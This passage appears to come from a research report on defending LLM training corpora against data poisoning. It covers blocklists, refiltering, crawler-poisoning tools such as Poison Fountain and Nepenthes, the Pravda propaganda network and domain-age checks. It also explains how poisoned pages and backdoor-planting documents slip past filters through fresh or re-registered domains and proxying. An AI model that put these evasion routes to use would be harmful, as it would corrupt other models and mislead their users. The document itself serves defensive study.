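The closest thing to a list against poisoning comes from another project. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes URL blocklists aimed at domains linked to propaganda, after reports that falsehoods from Russian state-controlled media had reached language models through the web. These lists at least target publishers who spread material on purpose, but they can only include publishers that somebody has already identified. The team also reviewed the 300 most frequent domains in each language and removed unsafe and machine-translated sources. This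 is a sensible way to find large problems, but a new site with a few hundred pages would not appear in the top 300.

The way developers choose filters may explain why security has received so little attention. FineWeb's developers trained small models on differently filtered versions of the data and kept the filters that raised benchmark scores. *DataComp-LM*, the project behind the DCLM corpus, compared filters on the same principle and concluded that filtering with a trained model is key to a good corpus. Removing 250 poisoned documents from a corpus of billions would not change those scores, so a filter that did this perfectly would still look useless in such a test.

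### Why fresh domains get through

A blocklist can remove a page from a new domain only after a person or a robot notices the site, the maintainer adds it to the list, and the developer obtains an updated copy. The crawler may have stored the page before then.

Suppose someone registers a domain in March and a crawler fetches its pages in April. A visitor reports the site in June, and the maintainer adds it to the blocklist that week. A developer who filters the April crawl with a July copy of the blocklist removes the pages, but one who uses a May copy keeps them, however quickly the maintainer acted on the report.

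Some security lists are updated more often than UT1. The *URLhaus Malicious URL Blocklist*, a filter for browser extensions that draws on a database of addresses that distribute malware, is updated twice a day. A delay of hours matters a lot to people browsing the web, because a malicious site can harm visitors on its first day. Corpus developers often filter a crawl months after it was made, so a delay of a few days seldom matters to them.

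Whether anyone reports the site matters more. Some victims of phishing sites complain, but visitors to a poisoned page that reads like an ordinary forum answer have no reason to, and any effect would appear only in a model trained much later. UT1's robots would probably miss the page too, since they look for things like adult sites and follow known indexes and addresses. A site can also get past the filter without looking innocent, as the machine-generated junk page in the released version of FineWeb shows.

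The number of entries also looks small next to the number of domains changing hands. By Infoblox's count, more expired domains get new owners on an average day than there were phishing and malware entries in RefinedWeb's copy, which had accumulated over years. Most of those buyers presumably mean no harm, but maintainers who rely on reports could not examine them all.

Whether an expired domain is on a blocklist depends on what its previous owner did. If the old site was respectable, the domain is probably not on any list when the new owner takes over. If the old site was pornographic, the new owner's pages will probably be removed from the start. An attacker can avoid such domains, but an honest buyer may never learn why their site is missing from corpora.

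In the formula for the attacker's cost, d is the share of the attacker's fresh domains that these lists would catch. Nobody has measured it, and the removal shares in the table can't be used as an estimate because they describe the web as a whole. If the lists caught 1% of the fresh domains, the attacker would need about 1% more domains.

Text from a blocklisted domain can also survive on other sites. FineWeb's developers note that aggregators and mirrors repeat the same content across many domains. If a mirror copies a poisoned page, a blocklist removes only the copies on listed domains.

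TxT360 uses the number of years a document has stayed online as a quality signal, which happens to disadvantage new pages. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on a later LLM360 model, calls this signal simple but effective. The team uses such signals to decide which documents to repeat during training, so a new page is repeated less often but stays in the corpus.

### What filtering again can repair

Each FineWeb record includes the page's URL and crawl date, so applying a better blocklist to old pages is fairly easy. When investigators expose a group of poisoned sites, anyone with the dataset can find and delete their pages, including those crawled years earlier.

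*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a source filter applied to existing corpora. The developers dropped pages if the site's robots.txt, the file where site owners state what crawlers may fetch, excluded Common Crawl's crawler as of July 2024, or if the site had no such file. The aim was to respect copyright opt-outs, but the same method would work for a newly published list of poisoned domains.

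A dataset is harder to correct once other people have copies. In January 2025, Hugging Face removed certain domains from FineWeb after a legal demand, but earlier versions can still be downloaded. A team that pinned its training data to an older version for reproducibility would still have the removed pages.

Deduplication complicates the repair. Within each crawl, FineWeb's pipeline groups near-identical pages and keeps one page from each group at random. If that page is on a domain that is later blocklisted, deleting it removes the text altogether, even if the raw crawl contained the same article on a legitimate site. To get the article back, the developer would have to repeat the process from the raw crawl. The pipeline treats each crawl separately, so a page that stayed online may appear in several crawls, and the repair has to cover all of them.

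The training mix for *K2-V2* includes about 950 billion words of questions and answers that another language model wrote from TxT360 documents. Deleting a poisoned page from TxT360 would not remove the questions and answers based on it unless the developers had recorded which page each came from. Whether a backdoor's trigger would survive this rewriting probably depends on the trigger.

Filtering the data again does not change a model that has already been trained. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors in experiments by Souly and colleagues, but the reliable remedy is to retrain without the poisoned documents. K2 Diamond is an unusually favorable case for retraining because Liu and colleagues published the exact order of its training data, divided into chunks that match saved copies of the model. One could find the first chunk with a poisoned page and repeat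 the training from the copy saved before it.

However, the team mixed the data so that each of the 360 chunks in the main stage had nearly the same composition. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly over those chunks, the first would appear in the first or second chunk, and restarting from there would repeat almost the entire run. A developer could restart later and hope that the model had seen too few poisoned documents to matter, but researchers have measured that threshold only for simple backdoors.

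### Legitimate sites on the lists

Blocklists also remove harmless sites. The best evidence comes from the RefinedWeb team, which applied UT1 to the 832 million test pages. UT1 matched 6.04 million of them, with between one and 79,000 pages per entry. The team inspected every entry that had matched more than 4,000 times and found popular blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites among them.

Fewer than 100 domains were wrongly listed, but Penedo and colleagues say they accounted for a significant part of what the list removed, because each had thousands of pages. The team deleted these entries from its copy. A few mistakes about large sites can remove more text than thousands of mistakes about small ones, and checking the largest matches by hand is an easy way to find them.

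The list matched 6.04 million pages, so at most about 1,500 of its 4.6 million entries can have exceeded the 4,000 matches that prompted an inspection. Nobody checked the rest in this way. A local newspaper listed by mistake, with 2,000 pages in the sample, would have stayed on the list, and its owner would have had no way of noticing.

Large platforms get onto adult lists largely because of what their users post. UT1's list covers sites devoted to adult content and also sites where users can post it, including several social networks. That makes sense for a school that wants to keep pupils off a platform, but in a training corpus it removes every blog on the platform because some are adult. Robots that add sites automatically presumably make mistakes as well, and a domain can stay listed after an honest buyer takes it over.

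RefinedWeb also blocked sites that its developers considered excellent, including Wikipedia, arXiv and GitHub. They wanted to show how well models could perform when trained on ordinary web pages alone, and to let others combine RefinedWeb with collections that already contained those sources. A developer who copied these blocklist entries without adding the sources separately would accidentally exclude Wikipedia.

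The methods maintainers use to limit false listings also leave gaps. The *URLhaus Malicious URL Blocklist* omits known false positives and any domain on a list of the million most popular. This keeps large sites from being blocked by mistake, but the filter might miss a popular domain that somebody had just taken over. The list also omits addresses that have gone offline. That is reasonable for a browser, since nobody can visit them, but a corpus may still contain pages that the crawler stored before the site disappeared. To catch those pages, a developer would need the full database with its dates.

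### Old copies

A correction to a blocklist affects a corpus only if the developers fetch the list again. To filter RedPajama, one of its web sources, the Lucie team relied on labels that RedPajama's makers had already attached to addresses found on UT1. Sites listed since those labels were made would pass, and sites that UT1 had since removed would still be excluded. LLM360 may not have updated its list either. The history of its *url_blocklist.py* (2024), a file in its online account of TxT360, shows a single version, from September 2024, though the pipeline itself may use a different copy.

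The same question applies to Dolma 3 on a larger scale. RefinedWeb appeared in June 2023, and Dolma 3's crawls run until December 2024. If Dolma 3's developers reused the lists without updating them, the filter would lack every domain that UT1 added in the last year and a half of that period, including the new domains in the most recent crawls.

A recent copy of a blocklist can wrongly remove pages from old crawls. Dolma 3 includes pages from 2013, and a domain that now hosts a gambling site may have belonged to a sports club then. Filtering with an undated list removes the club's pages too. To avoid this, a developer would need to apply each entry only to pages crawled after it was added, or after the domain last changed hands. UT1 changes several times a week, so an archive of old versions would show when each entry was added. The date a domain changed hands has to come from registration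 data.

Corpus makers can keep filtering mistakes reversible by labelling pages instead of deleting them. According to the FineWeb paper by Penedo and colleagues, RedPajama's second version provides 84 crawls unfiltered, with labels that record what various filters would have removed. Users can ignore a label they distrust or replace an old one. However, every user has to store and process the unwanted pages, and a user who ignores all the labels trains on those pages too.

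## Publicly known poison sources: Poison Fountain, Nepenthes and the Pravda network

Some poison sources are publicly known, whereas a small new domain may never be reported to a blocklist. Programmers have released tools that feed bad data to AI crawlers and have posted the addresses where they run them. A French government agency has exposed a network of propaganda sites. Sources like these should be the easiest for blocklists to keep out of a training corpus.

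### Tools that feed crawlers

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates flawed text and code for AI crawlers to collect. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the service launched in early January 2026. Its makers write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they regard as a threat to humanity. An anonymous participant told the technology site The Register that members of the project work for major American AI companies.

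Nepenthes, released in January 2025, is a tarpit that serves crawlers an endless maze of pages that link only to more such pages. A simple program generates the text by stringing together words that tended to follow one another in a sample, so phrases look plausible but the whole is meaningless. The maze is mainly meant to waste crawlers' time, whereas Poison Fountain's makers want their text to end up in training data. Iocaine is a similar tarpit by a different developer.

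In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Yage Zhang and colleagues traced the output of these three tools from the web into corpora. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, and three of the researchers read a sample of 322. Of these, 68% contained at least one error, such as a call to a nonexistent function, a false fact or reversed logic. One otherwise ordinary sports report named a baseball team that does not exist.

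The researchers also gave six language models the same instructions as the human readers. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement, the best model scored 0.57 against the human labels, while the humans scored 0.92 among themselves. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026, and a better one might do well at a higher cost per page. Still, a developer who can't cheaply tell good pages from bad by reading them has more reason to check where they came from.

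### What Common Crawl stored

To find sources, the team searched Reddit, where people who oppose AI announce and discuss such tools. They gathered 173 candidate addresses and dropped news links, code-hosting sites and placeholders. That left eight endpoints, public web addresses that someone had disclosed as serving generated content. The team then downloaded everything stored from these endpoints in Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, and counted only pages that contained a tool's output.

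| Endpoint | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's own service | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made maze | 179 | 55 |
| Five others | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The five empty results had little to do with anyone recognising the source. One site blocked AI crawlers itself, one showed its text only in a browser, one returned error messages and one served ordinary blog posts. Common Crawl had no record of the fifth, an independent site running Poison Fountain.

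Fourteen documents in six months is a small number for a service with press coverage and its own Reddit forum. It is also far below the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Even that comparison overstates Poison Fountain's strength, because those 250 documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, while each Poison Fountain document has its own errors. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, so nobody knows what effect more documents would have.

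Of the three sources, only Nepenthes could have reached FineWeb, whose crawls end in June 2025. Common Crawl had stored 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze in four of those crawls. The team searched two of the four, which held 36 of the pages, and found one page in the released corpus. Its timestamp matches Common Crawl's record to the second. The page came from a crawl that held 34 maze pages, so finding one is about what FineWeb's 3.0% survival rate for the maze would predict.

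### Survival rates without a source check

The team also ran samples of each tool's output through copies of four published pipelines. Three of them process web text: FineWeb, DCLM and C4, an older corpus built from Common Crawl. The share of documents that survived varied widely:

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
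| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Most ordinary pages fail because they are not in English, so the last row makes the filters look worse than they are. Among ordinary pages that pass the language check, 33.2% survive FineWeb and 46.8% survive C4. FineWeb's filters therefore remove Poison Fountain text more often than normal English pages, while C4's remove the two at about the same rate. Most of the Poison Fountain text that FineWeb rejected broke a rule about form rather than being caught for its mistakes, and the same rule removes genuine technical documentation even more often.

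The fourth pipeline, StarCoder2, prepares source code. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files, although 66.5% of the code the team audited was defective. The team assumed that somebody uploads the code to the public repositories StarCoder2 draws on, but the code has not been shown to reach the pipeline that way. A tool called Slopinator already uploads it automatically, but the study did not look for its uploads.

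These rates are weak evidence of how well blocklists work. *Anti-AI in the Wild* describes the four pipelines in its appendix, and only FineWeb's includes a URL filter. C4, DCLM and StarCoder2 are described as filtering on content alone. Even FineWeb's filter had few URLs to check, because the researchers generated the Nepenthes and Iocaine samples on their own machines and the pages never had a public address. A blocklist that included Poison Fountain's domain would have removed all 14 archived documents, whatever they contained.

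The maze page in the released FineWeb dataset got past a working URL filter, although Nepenthes had been public since January 2025. The filter's blocklist has no category that covers tarpits.

### Why a list of known hashes fails

Lists of content hashes, like those that LAION used against suspected child abuse images, work only when the same file turns up again. Poison Fountain writes a new response to each request, so the hash of one document will rarely match a later one. All 14 captures of its output were different documents, as were 98% of the 2,000 responses that the team collected.

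To test whether distinctive details recurred even if whole documents did not, the researchers extracted names, version numbers and snippets of code from the 2,000 responses and checked which appeared more than once. Every planted error they had confirmed by hand appeared exactly once. The details that recurred were genuine, such as licence notices and function names that the service reuses from its source material, so searching for them finds ordinary pages.

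They also tried looking for function names that do not exist, using a reference table built from half of a large code collection. The method flagged 61.5% of the genuine names in the other half as invented, because it treated any name missing from the table as fake. The team gave up on tracing content and relied on crawl records, which show the address each document came from and when.

Hashes would work better against the blogger's homemade maze, which reuses a small set of pages. One page appeared at 13 addresses, and ordinary deduplication already removes most of the copies.

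### Whose domain to block

A rule that blocks a domain stays valid however often the service changes its output. Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and a text-based filter would have had to adapt to each one. Blocking the domain also removes no legitimate content if the domain serves nothing else.

However, the project asks other site owners to take part, and how well a domain block works depends on how they do so. Some add links to the service, as Landymore describes. A crawler that follows such a link stores the poisoned page under the service's own address, so the developer can block the service and keep the linking site. Others set up their servers to pass crawlers' requests on to the service and return the answer as their own page. The crawler then stores the poison under the owner's domain, so a block on the service's domain misses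 it.

Suppose a hobbyist has published posts about clock repair for ten years and in March 2026 starts passing crawlers' requests on to a source of poisoned text. Blocking the domain removes the poison, but also ten years of posts from earlier crawls. A blocklist entry that applies only to crawls after the change would keep those posts. It would still discard genuine text if only some pages return poison, but not if the hobbyist redirects every crawler request. Human visitors still see the normal posts, so someone who checks the site in a browser would find no reason to list it.

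So far this downside is mostly hypothetical. The team found only one independent site running Poison Fountain among the eight endpoints, and Common Crawl had stored nothing from it. Operators of the other sites may not have posted about them.

### Disclosures as a signal

Zhang and colleagues recommend that AI developers treat disclosures in online communities as a signal that does not depend on content. This would mean following the forums where people announce poisoning tools, checking the addresses and adding them to a blocklist. The work seems manageable, since Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the forum devoted to it, and only 151 of the 3,312 anti-AI actions that the team identified on Reddit involved data poisoning.

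The recommendation rests on the observation that all three captured sources came from community posts. This is weak support, because the team built its list of endpoints from such posts and could hardly have found any other kind of source. The team also checked two hosts run by Iocaine's developer, which no post in its data had disclosed, and found 4,353 distinct documents from them in Common Crawl. A blocklist based only on disclosures would have missed these documents, which make up 88.5% of all the captured output.

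The miss would have done little harm, since filters remove almost all of Iocaine's output. It would also be easy to fix by looking up the domains that each tool's developer owns. But it shows that a disclosure list should start from the tools and their makers as well as from posts that name an address.

Disclosures can also be wrong. Of the 173 candidates, 165 were not disclosed sources of generated content, and one of the remaining eight served ordinary blog posts. Anyone could also name a site they dislike. The researchers avoided such mistakes by reading the archived pages, and a blocklist maintainer would need to do the same before listing a domain.

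The people who post these addresses want others to copy or admire the tools. If developers blocked every disclosed address, operators who care about reaching a corpus would presumably stop disclosing them. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor would never post one. Blocking disclosed addresses therefore brings d, the share of domains removed in the formula for the number of domains an attacker needs, close to one for activists who announce themselves but leaves it at zero for everyone else.

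### The Pravda network's domains

The French agency VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network, named after the Russian word for truth, on 12 February 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network's sites produce nothing original and republish items from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes five sites for Western readers that were all registered on 24 June 2023, used the same server in Russia, and had the same page code, layout and outside links. In the second part of its report, VIGINUM counted 193 sites in the whole network.

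A copy of Wikipedia's article *Pravda network* lists the waves in which the sites appeared. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), adds a small group from April 2024.

| Appeared | Sites | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| from 2013 | 147 | places in Russia and Ukraine |
| April to December 2022 | 41 | Russian-speaking Ukraine |
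| 24 June 2023 | 5 | Western countries that support Ukraine |
| 20 to 26 March 2024 | 31 | Europe, Africa and Asia |
| 26 April 2024 | 4 | the Baltic states and Moldova |

The first three groups add up to VIGINUM's 193 sites. The five Western sites had been running for more than seven months before anyone could have copied their names from the report into a blocklist. Less than six weeks after the first report, the network's operators began adding 31 more sites, so a developer who used the February list in April would have missed about one site in seven.

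Later counts measure different things, so they don't show a clear growth trend. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* covered 108 new domains and subdomains. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports 150 domains, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* reports 182 domains and subdomains. Many of the 147 oldest sites are no longer active.

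According to DFRLab, the Pravda network's operators tried to bring everything under one domain in autumn 2024 and early 2025, using 140 subdomains for more than 83 countries and regions. Counting subdomains matters because the network can grow by adding them, which is free and leaves no new registration record. Using one domain also helps defenders whose filters match registered domains, since a single entry covers all 140 subdomains.

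### Pravda pages in crawls and corpora

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl for the English-language part of the network. The archive held 37 of its articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, while the site itself grew even faster. The lab thinks Common Crawl's crawler began to rate the domain more highly. Links from other sites influence that rating, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) had found links to the network in many language editions of Wikipedia, including Bashkir and Tatar. Nobody has tested whether those links raised the domain's rating.

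VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network nine months before Common Crawl began to store its English site in volume, so developers had a warning they would not have had for an unknown new domain. A blocklist with only the five Western domains would have needed an update to match the new shared domain, which DFRLab had published by February 2025. A developer who filters the 2025 crawls with a current list can remove those 40,000 pages with one entry.

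Nobody appears to have published a count of the network's pages in FineWeb or Dolma 3, so the number in released corpora is unclear. If FineWeb's filters treated the network's pages like other English ones, about a third of the 40,000, or some 13,000, would survive. This is only a rough guess, because the version of FineWeb that researchers have examined ends in June 2025 and deduplication should remove many of the pages, which are largely identical.

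Some counts exist for the state media that the Pravda network copies. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) compiled the web domains of state media outlets and searched for them in FineWeb and FineWeb2. They found 8.26 million English pages from Russian outlets and 6.22 million in other languages. These numbers include repeated captures of the same page. Counting each article only once reduces the team's entire collection from 118 million articles to 58 million.

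The English pages from Russian state outlets outnumber the archived Pravda pages by about two hundred to one. A developer who blocked only the Pravda network would remove copies but keep many of the originals. FineWeb's URL filter let the state outlets' pages through, even though the European Union has banned several Russian state-controlled outlets from broadcasting since March 2022.

### Trained models or web searches

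The claim that the Pravda network has corrupted chatbots comes mainly from an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. The Decoder reports that 48.2% of the answers in the audit identified the network's claim as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

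The audit does not show that the false claims came from training. Many chatbots search the web while answering and use the pages they find, which doesn't change the model itself. Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network is infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which suggests that the claims came from search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) nevertheless presented the finding as one about training data. The non-profit American Sunlight Project was more careful in its report shortly before the audit, saying that the content was likely reaching training data.

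Search and training need different defences against poisoned pages. If a chatbot finds a bad page by searching, its operator can block the domain, which fixes the problem from the next answer on. Blocking the domain doesn't undo what a model has already learned from the page.

The peer-reviewed paper *LLMs grooming or data voids?* challenges NewsGuard's conclusion. On 22 April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a site from the Pravda network in 34 answers, or 8%, almost all of them from Copilot. Four of those 34 answers used the site to back up the false claim.

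The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. Three questions concerned widely debunked claims, five came from NewsGuard and five matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. Almost all the citations came in response to the NewsGuard questions (14) and the questions about obscure stories (20). They argue that successful manipulation would have produced citations across all kinds of questions.

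That argument is less convincing than the counts. A network that publishes huge numbers of articles on minor events would also fill data voids, and a chatbot would then cite it on those obscure questions. The paper acknowledges that somebody can create a void deliberately. Lawfare describes both accidental exposure through data voids and deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems, which fits the evidence better than either explanation alone.

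The paper's criticisms of the audit are more convincing. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its rules for classifying answers, and its questions were obscure. It may also have counted answers that mentioned a claim in order to reject it. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, describes a quick test, which it calls anecdotal, of two of the claims NewsGuard used. ChatGPT and Copilot both called them false. However, only one of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without endorsing the claim identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one source among "conflicting reports".

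Neither team tested the models with web search switched off, so neither could separate the effects of training from those of retrieval. Common Crawl's records make training an unlikely explanation for the 2025 results. In November 2024, four months before NewsGuard published, the archive held only 37 articles from the English site. The chatbots' makers could have collected the pages with their own crawlers, but nobody has shown that they did. Search engines do return such pages. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of search results on twenty Russian propaganda narratives, reports that 15% of its documents came from domains on a blocklist of Russian propaganda sites.

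### What memory tests have found

In its 2026 study, DFRLab tried to test directly whether a model had been trained on Pravda network articles. The lab gave the opening sentence of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A model that has seen an article often enough might continue it word for word. The test was inconclusive because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

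The lab therefore tested older propaganda:

- An article from January 2023 by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had stored it at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost verbatim.
- Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the lab could not get the model to reproduce any of them.
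- A network of Chinese public relations firms, which Google calls Glassbridge, had news pages that Common Crawl stored without their text. The model could not reproduce those, but it did reproduce a Chinese state broadcaster's press release almost word for word.

These results show that propaganda from a well-known outlet can enter a model, and that its presence in Common Crawl poorly predicts whether it does. A model may have been trained on a page it cannot reproduce, since models memorise only some of their training text. A model that can recite an article does not necessarily repeat its claims when asked about the subject.

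DFRLab concludes that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy, and cites the finding that 250 documents suffice to compromise a model. The evidence does not support that much confidence, because that finding is about backdoors. A backdoor relies on a rare trigger that no other document mentions, whereas Pravda's claims about Ukraine compete with an enormous amount of other writing. For such claims, Pravda's share of the text on a subject probably matters more than the number of pages, and that share will be higher in languages with little training data.

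Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Waight and others in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. The Pravda network's effect has not been tested this way. In principle, it could be tested by comparing an open model trained on the 2025 crawls with a second model trained on the same data without the network's domains.

### What a block on known propaganda costs

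*TildeOpen LLM* describes a model whose developers blocked the Pravda network from its training data, using blocklists of domains restricted under EU law. They count the Pravda sites among those domains and describe complying with the restrictions as a legal obligation rather than a research decision. To their knowledge, nobody had previously filtered a language model's training data for Russian state propaganda. They have not formally evaluated the model for political bias, so the effect of the filtering is unclear.

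After applying the domain lists, the makers still found a good deal of propaganda in the Russian text, so they sorted that text by topic into 200 groups and removed the groups about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This took out about 5% of the Russian documents. The makers acknowledge that they may have lost public discussion from places such as forums. Russian documents opposing the war were probably removed along with those defending it.

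Blocking all state media would remove a far larger share of the text in some languages. Li and colleagues found that state outlets supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and governments control the outlets behind more than half of those pages. Both languages already have little text to train on.

Deciding which outlets belong on such a list is also difficult. Li and colleagues used ratings from State Media Monitor, a database that classifies outlets by how much the government controls them. In 2025 the database changed its rating of the US Agency for Global Media, which includes Voice of America, from independent to controlled. Under the new rating, a rule against controlled outlets would remove about 9.2 million English pages from American broadcasters, more than the 8.26 million from Russian ones. Under the previous year's rating, the rule would have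 removed none of the American pages.

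## Domain age and registration records

Every domain gets a record when someone registers it, so registration data cover even domains that nobody has examined, which blocklists miss. A developer could use these records to reject or delay pages from very new domains. They could also help the developer find old domains that have changed hands, so that a new owner does not inherit the trust the previous one earned.

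No documented training corpus appears to do either. Graf and colleagues describe no such step in the Dolma 3 filters, nor do the published accounts of RefinedWeb, FineWeb and DCLM, though a company could use registration data without announcing it. The closest documented practice is TxT360's preference for documents that have stayed online for years, but this depends on the page, not the domain's registration. Nearly all the evidence on registration data therefore comes from people who fight phishing and spam, and their problem differs from a corpus developer's.

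### What a registration record contains

An organisation called a registry runs each top-level domain (the last part of a domain name, such as .com or .nl), and registrars sell the names under it. Together they hold a record for each domain with its creation and expiry dates, registrar, status, name servers (the machines that answer DNS queries about it), an address for abuse reports, and the registrant (the person or organisation that leased the name).

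Anyone can request the public part of this record through WHOIS or its successor, the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP). *WHOIS Right?* (Fernandez, Hureau and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. WHOIS dates from 1982 and returns plain text in a layout that varies between registries, and Bolivia's registry returns records in Spanish. RDAP dates from 2015 and returns the same kind of information in a fixed format that software can read. With either protocol, a full lookup can take three steps, in which the user finds the server for the top-level domain, asks it for the record and then follows a referral to the registrar for details the registry does not hold.

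To comply with the European Union's data protection law, registries and registrars usually redact the registrant's name and contact details. The creation date normally stays visible for generic domains such as .com and .org, because ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, requires their registries to publish it. An outsider can usually learn when the current registration began, but has to guess whether the registrant is still the same.

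Country-code domains are harder to check for age. Infoblox reports that many of their registries publish no creation date. Fernandez and colleagues found that all 1,152 generic top-level domains offered RDAP, the standard protocol for looking up registration records, but only 9% of the 309 country-code ones did. A filter that rejected every domain without a date would discard much of some countries' web. If it accepted them all, it would have no age check for those countries' domains.

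### Looking up millions of domains

Fernandez and colleagues gathered 493 million domain names and removed those that no longer existed or lacked a known WHOIS or RDAP server, which left 200 million. Querying them all would have taken several months, so they drew a random sample of 55 million and collected 164 million records in December 2022.

For 7.6% of the sampled domains, the records disagreed on an important field, such as the creation date, the name servers or the registrar's identification number. The share with a disputed creation date must be smaller, since the 7.6% covers all of these fields. Reliability may also have changed since 2022. In December 2024, ICANN (2024) told registries and registrars that their conformance with the RDAP specifications was "still very low", a month before it made RDAP the definitive source for generic domains.

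Registries also limit how fast anyone can look up registration records. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) cites a limit of 7,200 queries an hour at one registry operator. At that rate, checking ten million domains from a single internet address would take 58 days. A developer can spread the queries over several addresses, as Sommese and colleagues did. Later crawls would need new lookups mainly for domains that earlier crawls did not contain.

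A registration lookup uses more resources than a blocklist check, which uses almost none, so it belongs near the end of a pipeline, when only domains with at least one surviving page still need checking.

Old crawls pose a harder problem, because a lookup returns only the current registration. If that registration began after the crawl, the page was collected under an earlier one, whose age the record doesn't show. To filter a 2013 crawl by how old each domain was at the time, a developer needs an archive of old records. Security companies keep such archives, and researchers maintain a historical collection of zone files.

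### Zone files and certificate logs

A zone file lists every domain with a name server under a given top-level domain. ICANN runs a service that gives approved users a daily copy for most generic top-level domains. Comparing two days' files reveals the new names without individual lookups. Most country registries do not take part, though a few, including those of Sweden and Switzerland, make their files available.

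Certificate logs fill some of the gaps. A website needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and the authorities that issue certificates record them in public logs. The logs therefore include names under country domains too, if someone has obtained a certificate for them.

Sommese and colleagues used these logs to measure what the daily zone files miss. From November 2023 to January 2024, they collected names from new certificates that were absent from the latest zone files. They looked up each name's registration time and queried its DNS records every ten minutes for two days. Of the 16.3 million new generic domains in that period, 6.8 million (42%) appeared in the logs before they appeared in the zone files. The team found half of those early names within 45 minutes of registration.

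About 1% of the early names, 68,042 domains, never appeared in a zone file because they were registered and removed between two daily copies. This count is a minimum, since the method cannot find a domain without a certificate. When checked against the Dutch registry's own records, the method had found 99 of the 334 .nl domains that had disappeared between two copies, or 29.6%.

This gap matters a great deal for phishing but very little for training data. More than half of the short-lived domains whose registration the team could confirm were gone within six hours, so a crawler that builds a new archive about once a month would almost never reach them. A poisoned site has to stay online long enough for a crawler to find it, and by then its domain is in the zone file.

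The study's test of blocklists is more useful to corpus developers. It followed 555,491 domains that did appear in zone files but disappeared before the end of the study. Registrars had presumably removed most of them for abuse or fraudulent payment. Ten blocklists, including three categories of the Toulouse list that RefinedWeb uses, together flagged 6.6% of these domains by the end of April 2024. That is about the nearest available figure to d, the share of an attacker's fresh domains that blocklists would remove. It is probably too high for poisoned sites, which give visitors less reason to complain. Even at 6.6%, an attacker would need only about 7% more domains to make up for those removed.

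### A lapsed domain with two ages

A domain's age can mean the time since anyone first saw it or the time since its latest registration. The two can differ by many years if the domain expired and was registered again. The first-seen date is tempting to use because old crawls provide it for free.

Suppose a village choir registers a .com domain in March 2009, and Common Crawl first stores its website in 2011. The choir later breaks up and lets the registration expire on 1 March 2025. *Game of Registrars* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) describes what usually happens next to a .com name. The registrar can hold it for up to 45 days, the registry then gives the old owner 30 days to recover it, and five days later the registry deletes it. If the registrar holds the choir's name for the full 45 days, it becomes free on 20 May, and a stranger registers it that day. A crawler visits on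 1 August, and the developer's filter rejects domains younger than 180 days.

The domain passes the filter if its age is counted from the first-seen date, which makes it 14 years old. If its age is counted from the latest creation date, it is 73 days old and the filter rejects it until mid-November. The table also covers two other ways a stranger could have obtained a domain that spring, and the case in which the choir keeps its domain.

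| What happened | First seen | Latest creation date | Filter on first-seen date | Filter on creation date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The choir renews | 2011 | March 2009 | accepts | accepts |
| A stranger registers the name after deletion | 2011 | 20 May 2025 | accepts | refuses |
| A stranger buys the name before deletion | 2011 | March 2009 | accepts | accepts |
| A stranger registers a fresh domain | summer 2025 | 20 May 2025 | refuses | refuses |

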